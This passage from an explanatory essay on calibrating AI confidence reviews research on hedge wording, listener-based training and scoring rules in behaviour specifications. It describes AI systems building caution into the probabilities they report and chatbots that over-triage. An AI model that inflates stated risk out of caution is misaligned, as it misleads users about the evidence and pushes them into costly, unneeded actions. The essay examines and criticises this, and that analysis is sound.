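Damani and colleagues tried a powerful version of this, training a second model of the same size to predict which of the conventionally trained model's answers were right. Calibration error on the reading task fell from 0.37 to 0.07, almost as low as with the combined reward. On new subjects it fell from 0.46 to 0.24, compared with 0.21 for the combined reward. The main drawback is having to run two large models.

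Correcting a number doesn't help someone who reads only "possibly". Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, carry the correction through to the wording:

1. Several language models read an answer and estimate how confident it would sound. The result is a range, since readers differ.
2. Platt scaling, fitted on answers already marked right or wrong, corrects the middle of that range.
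3. The system looks up hedges that convey the corrected confidence in a prepared list.
4. Another language model rewrites the answer with those hedges.

Suppose "It's possibly the thermostat" sounds 40% confident, but answers that sound 40% confident are right 80% of the time. The system would replace the phrase with one that sounds 80% confident, perhaps "It's very likely the thermostat". It would also weaken the phrasing of an answer that sounded too sure, so the same procedure corrects both errors.

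Across five models and three sets of questions, this cut calibration error by up to 58% on the subjects used to fit the correction. But language models judged how confident both the listed hedges and the answers sounded. Human readers disagree widely about hedges, so the improvement could easily be smaller for them.

### Training for a listener or a reader

Two methods from 2024 put the audience into the training itself, and their authors tested the results on people.

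Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, trained a model against a simulated listener. The model gave ten answers to each of 10,000 trivia questions. A second model then decided whether to accept each one, going by how it sounded, since the researchers had blanked out the answer itself. They ranked the outcomes and trained the first model to prefer the better ones:

1. A right answer that the listener accepts, or a wrong one that the listener rejects
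2. A right answer that the listener rejects
3. A wrong answer that the listener accepts

The researchers deliberately ordered the last two to favor caution, but this did not noticeably create underconfidence in their test with people. People accepted 47% fewer wrong answers from the trained model and did not reject significantly more right ones. The model had learned to sound surer when it was right, for instance by adding details, and to hedge when it was likely to be wrong. It also began to say "I don't know" more often, though it wasn't directly trained to.

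The test used 100 trivia questions, so it could have missed a modest rise in the number of correct answers rejected. The simulated listener also had a single threshold for accepting an answer, so the training did little to teach the model to distinguish a fairly safe answer from a near-certain one. That distinction matters to anyone whose threshold is higher than the listener's.

Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, avoided a fixed cut-off by rewarding wording that lets readers make accurate forecasts. They first had a model write many paragraphs on the same topic. Another model summarised these, attaching a confidence to each claim based on how often it appeared, and the first model learned to imitate the summaries. They then trained the first model with reinforcement learning. A simulated reader read a paragraph from the model and gave a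 probability for each possible answer to a related question. The training rewarded the model with the logarithm of the probability assigned to the true answer.

This reward penalises both errors. If the model's evidence justifies 80% confidence, the expected score is highest when the reader ends up at 80%, and it is lower if the model's wording leaves the reader at 60% or 95%. Deliberately unhelpful text also scores poorly, because the reader would then give the true answer a low probability.

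In tests with human and language-model readers, the trained model was significantly better calibrated than versions trained only to be factual, and about as accurate. The model was Llama 2 7B, which is very weak by today's standards. Both results are encouraging about the principle, but we can't tell from them how much a current chatbot's users would gain.

### New subjects

Calibration learned on one subject often fails on another. Damani and colleagues' best-calibrated reading model had a calibration error of 0.03 on familiar questions and 0.21 on six other question sets, where the untrained model's error was about twice as high. When the researchers sampled several conflicting answers to the same new question, the model's confidence in them tended to add up to more than 100%, so at least part of the remaining error was overconfidence.

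The reader-based training seems to generalize better. Band and colleagues trained on one set of general questions, and the advantage over the other versions held for scientific and biomedical questions and for biographies.

Wording has the same difficulty. For example, reading GPT-5's hedges on an unfamiliar set of questions produced the 26-point error described earlier. Liu and Cohan found an error of only 12 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but that model's internal confidence varied very little from one hedge to the next, so there was less to misjudge and users could learn less from its hedges.

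Even within one subject, calibration can change with the difficulty of the questions. In the mathematics results above, a model that was well calibrated on a mixture of problems would become underconfident if most of the problems were easy. A developer should therefore keep some subjects out of training, test on them, and report underconfidence and overconfidence separately for easy and hard questions. If the correction needed reverses direction between subjects, fitting a separate correction for each subject is safer than applying the average.

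### Keeping the probability separate from the advice

In Band and colleagues' method, the AI provides an accurate probability and the user weighs how bad each possible mistake would be for her. If the AI instead builds caution into the probability, that caution usually gets counted twice, first by the AI and then by the user.

The homeowner with the damp stain would call a plumber if the risk of a leak reached 10%. The AI has good reason to be 95% sure that there is no leak, so she should wait. But if training with the fourfold penalty has lowered the confidence it reports to 83%, she sees a 17% risk and calls. Her 10% threshold already treats a missed leak as nine times as bad as a needless visit. The AI's added caution makes her act as if it were 36 times as bad.

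An adviser that separates the two would estimate the risk, ask about the costs or assume some, and only then recommend an action. It could tell her: "There's about a 5% chance of a leak. Calling a plumber is worth it only if missing a leak would cost you more than 19 times as much as a wasted visit."

The triage study by Yamin and colleagues suggests that models can account for the harm of errors in this way, since GPT-5-mini caught more emergencies when it was told how bad it was to miss one.

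Critics of this approach can fairly say that people don't know how bad each kind of error would be for them. Few homeowners could say whether a missed leak is nine times as bad as a wasted visit. The break-even figure makes this easier, since a homeowner only has to judge whether her ratio is above or below 19. Someone with chest pain shouldn't have to do even that, so the AI needs sensible default ratios and should state them. Models would have to learn to do this, because they seldom state their assumptions unprompted. When Sadi and colleagues removed a key detail from their questions, the models mentioned the missing detail or stated what they had assumed in only 27 of 471 attempted answers.

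Harm to other people is a harder problem. If the leak would drip into the flat below, the homeowner may count only the damage to her own ceiling. The AI can include the neighbour's losses in its recommendation, but she can ignore the recommendation and act on the 5%. Where the possible harm to others is serious, it's reasonable for a provider or regulator to set the threshold instead of the user, and perhaps to withhold the probability from people likely to misuse it. The provider or regulator would still need an accurate probability to apply the threshold to.

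Some providers will prefer a fixed cautious default, such as sending everyone with chest pain to hospital. This rule is easy to audit, treats everyone alike and protects people who misread probabilities. It also protects the company, which is more likely to be blamed for a missed heart attack than for a thousand wasted visits. A provider can use a fixed default and still keep its risk estimates separate from its advice, as long as it puts the caution in the rule, where doctors can see it, argue about it and change it. If the provider raises the stated risk to 17% out of caution, nobody can tell how much of that figure is based on evidence.

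Separation doesn't make the rule itself sensible. Calibrating the confidence of the psychiatric chatbots described earlier, for example, would not have fixed their over-triage.

### What behaviour specifications ask for

Anthropic's constitution fits this division fairly well. Under it, Claude should not convey more or less confidence than it has, so it should not exaggerate a risk to make someone careful, but it can still make a cautious recommendation.

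OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec, since replaced, ranked answers from confident and right down to confident and wrong, with what seems to be a clear place for hedging in between. To train with this ranking, a developer has to turn it into numbers, and the choice of numbers matters a great deal.

Suppose a plain answer earns 2 points if right and −2 if wrong, a hedged one earns 1 or −1, and no answer earns 0. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is 4p − 2 when stated plainly and 2p − 1 when hedged. The plain answer scores higher whenever p is above 50%, and giving no answer is best whenever p is below 50%, so a model trained on these scores would learn never to hedge.

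Suppose instead that a plain answer earns 1 point if right and loses 3 if wrong, while a hedged answer earns or loses 0.6. The model should then answer plainly when it is more than about 86% sure, hedge between 50% and 86%, and decline below that. Both sets of scores follow OpenAI's ranking, so to guard against underconfidence, a specification would also have to set how sure a model should be before it drops the hedge.

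Specifications could also settle how a model should respond when a question lacks the information needed to answer it, which Tan and colleagues leave open. The model could reply "not enough information" with nearly 100% confidence, or give its best guess with confidence close to zero and point out what is missing. A grader that accepts only one of these replies will train the model to avoid the other. The second reply is probably more useful to most users, since they can often supply the missing information themselves.
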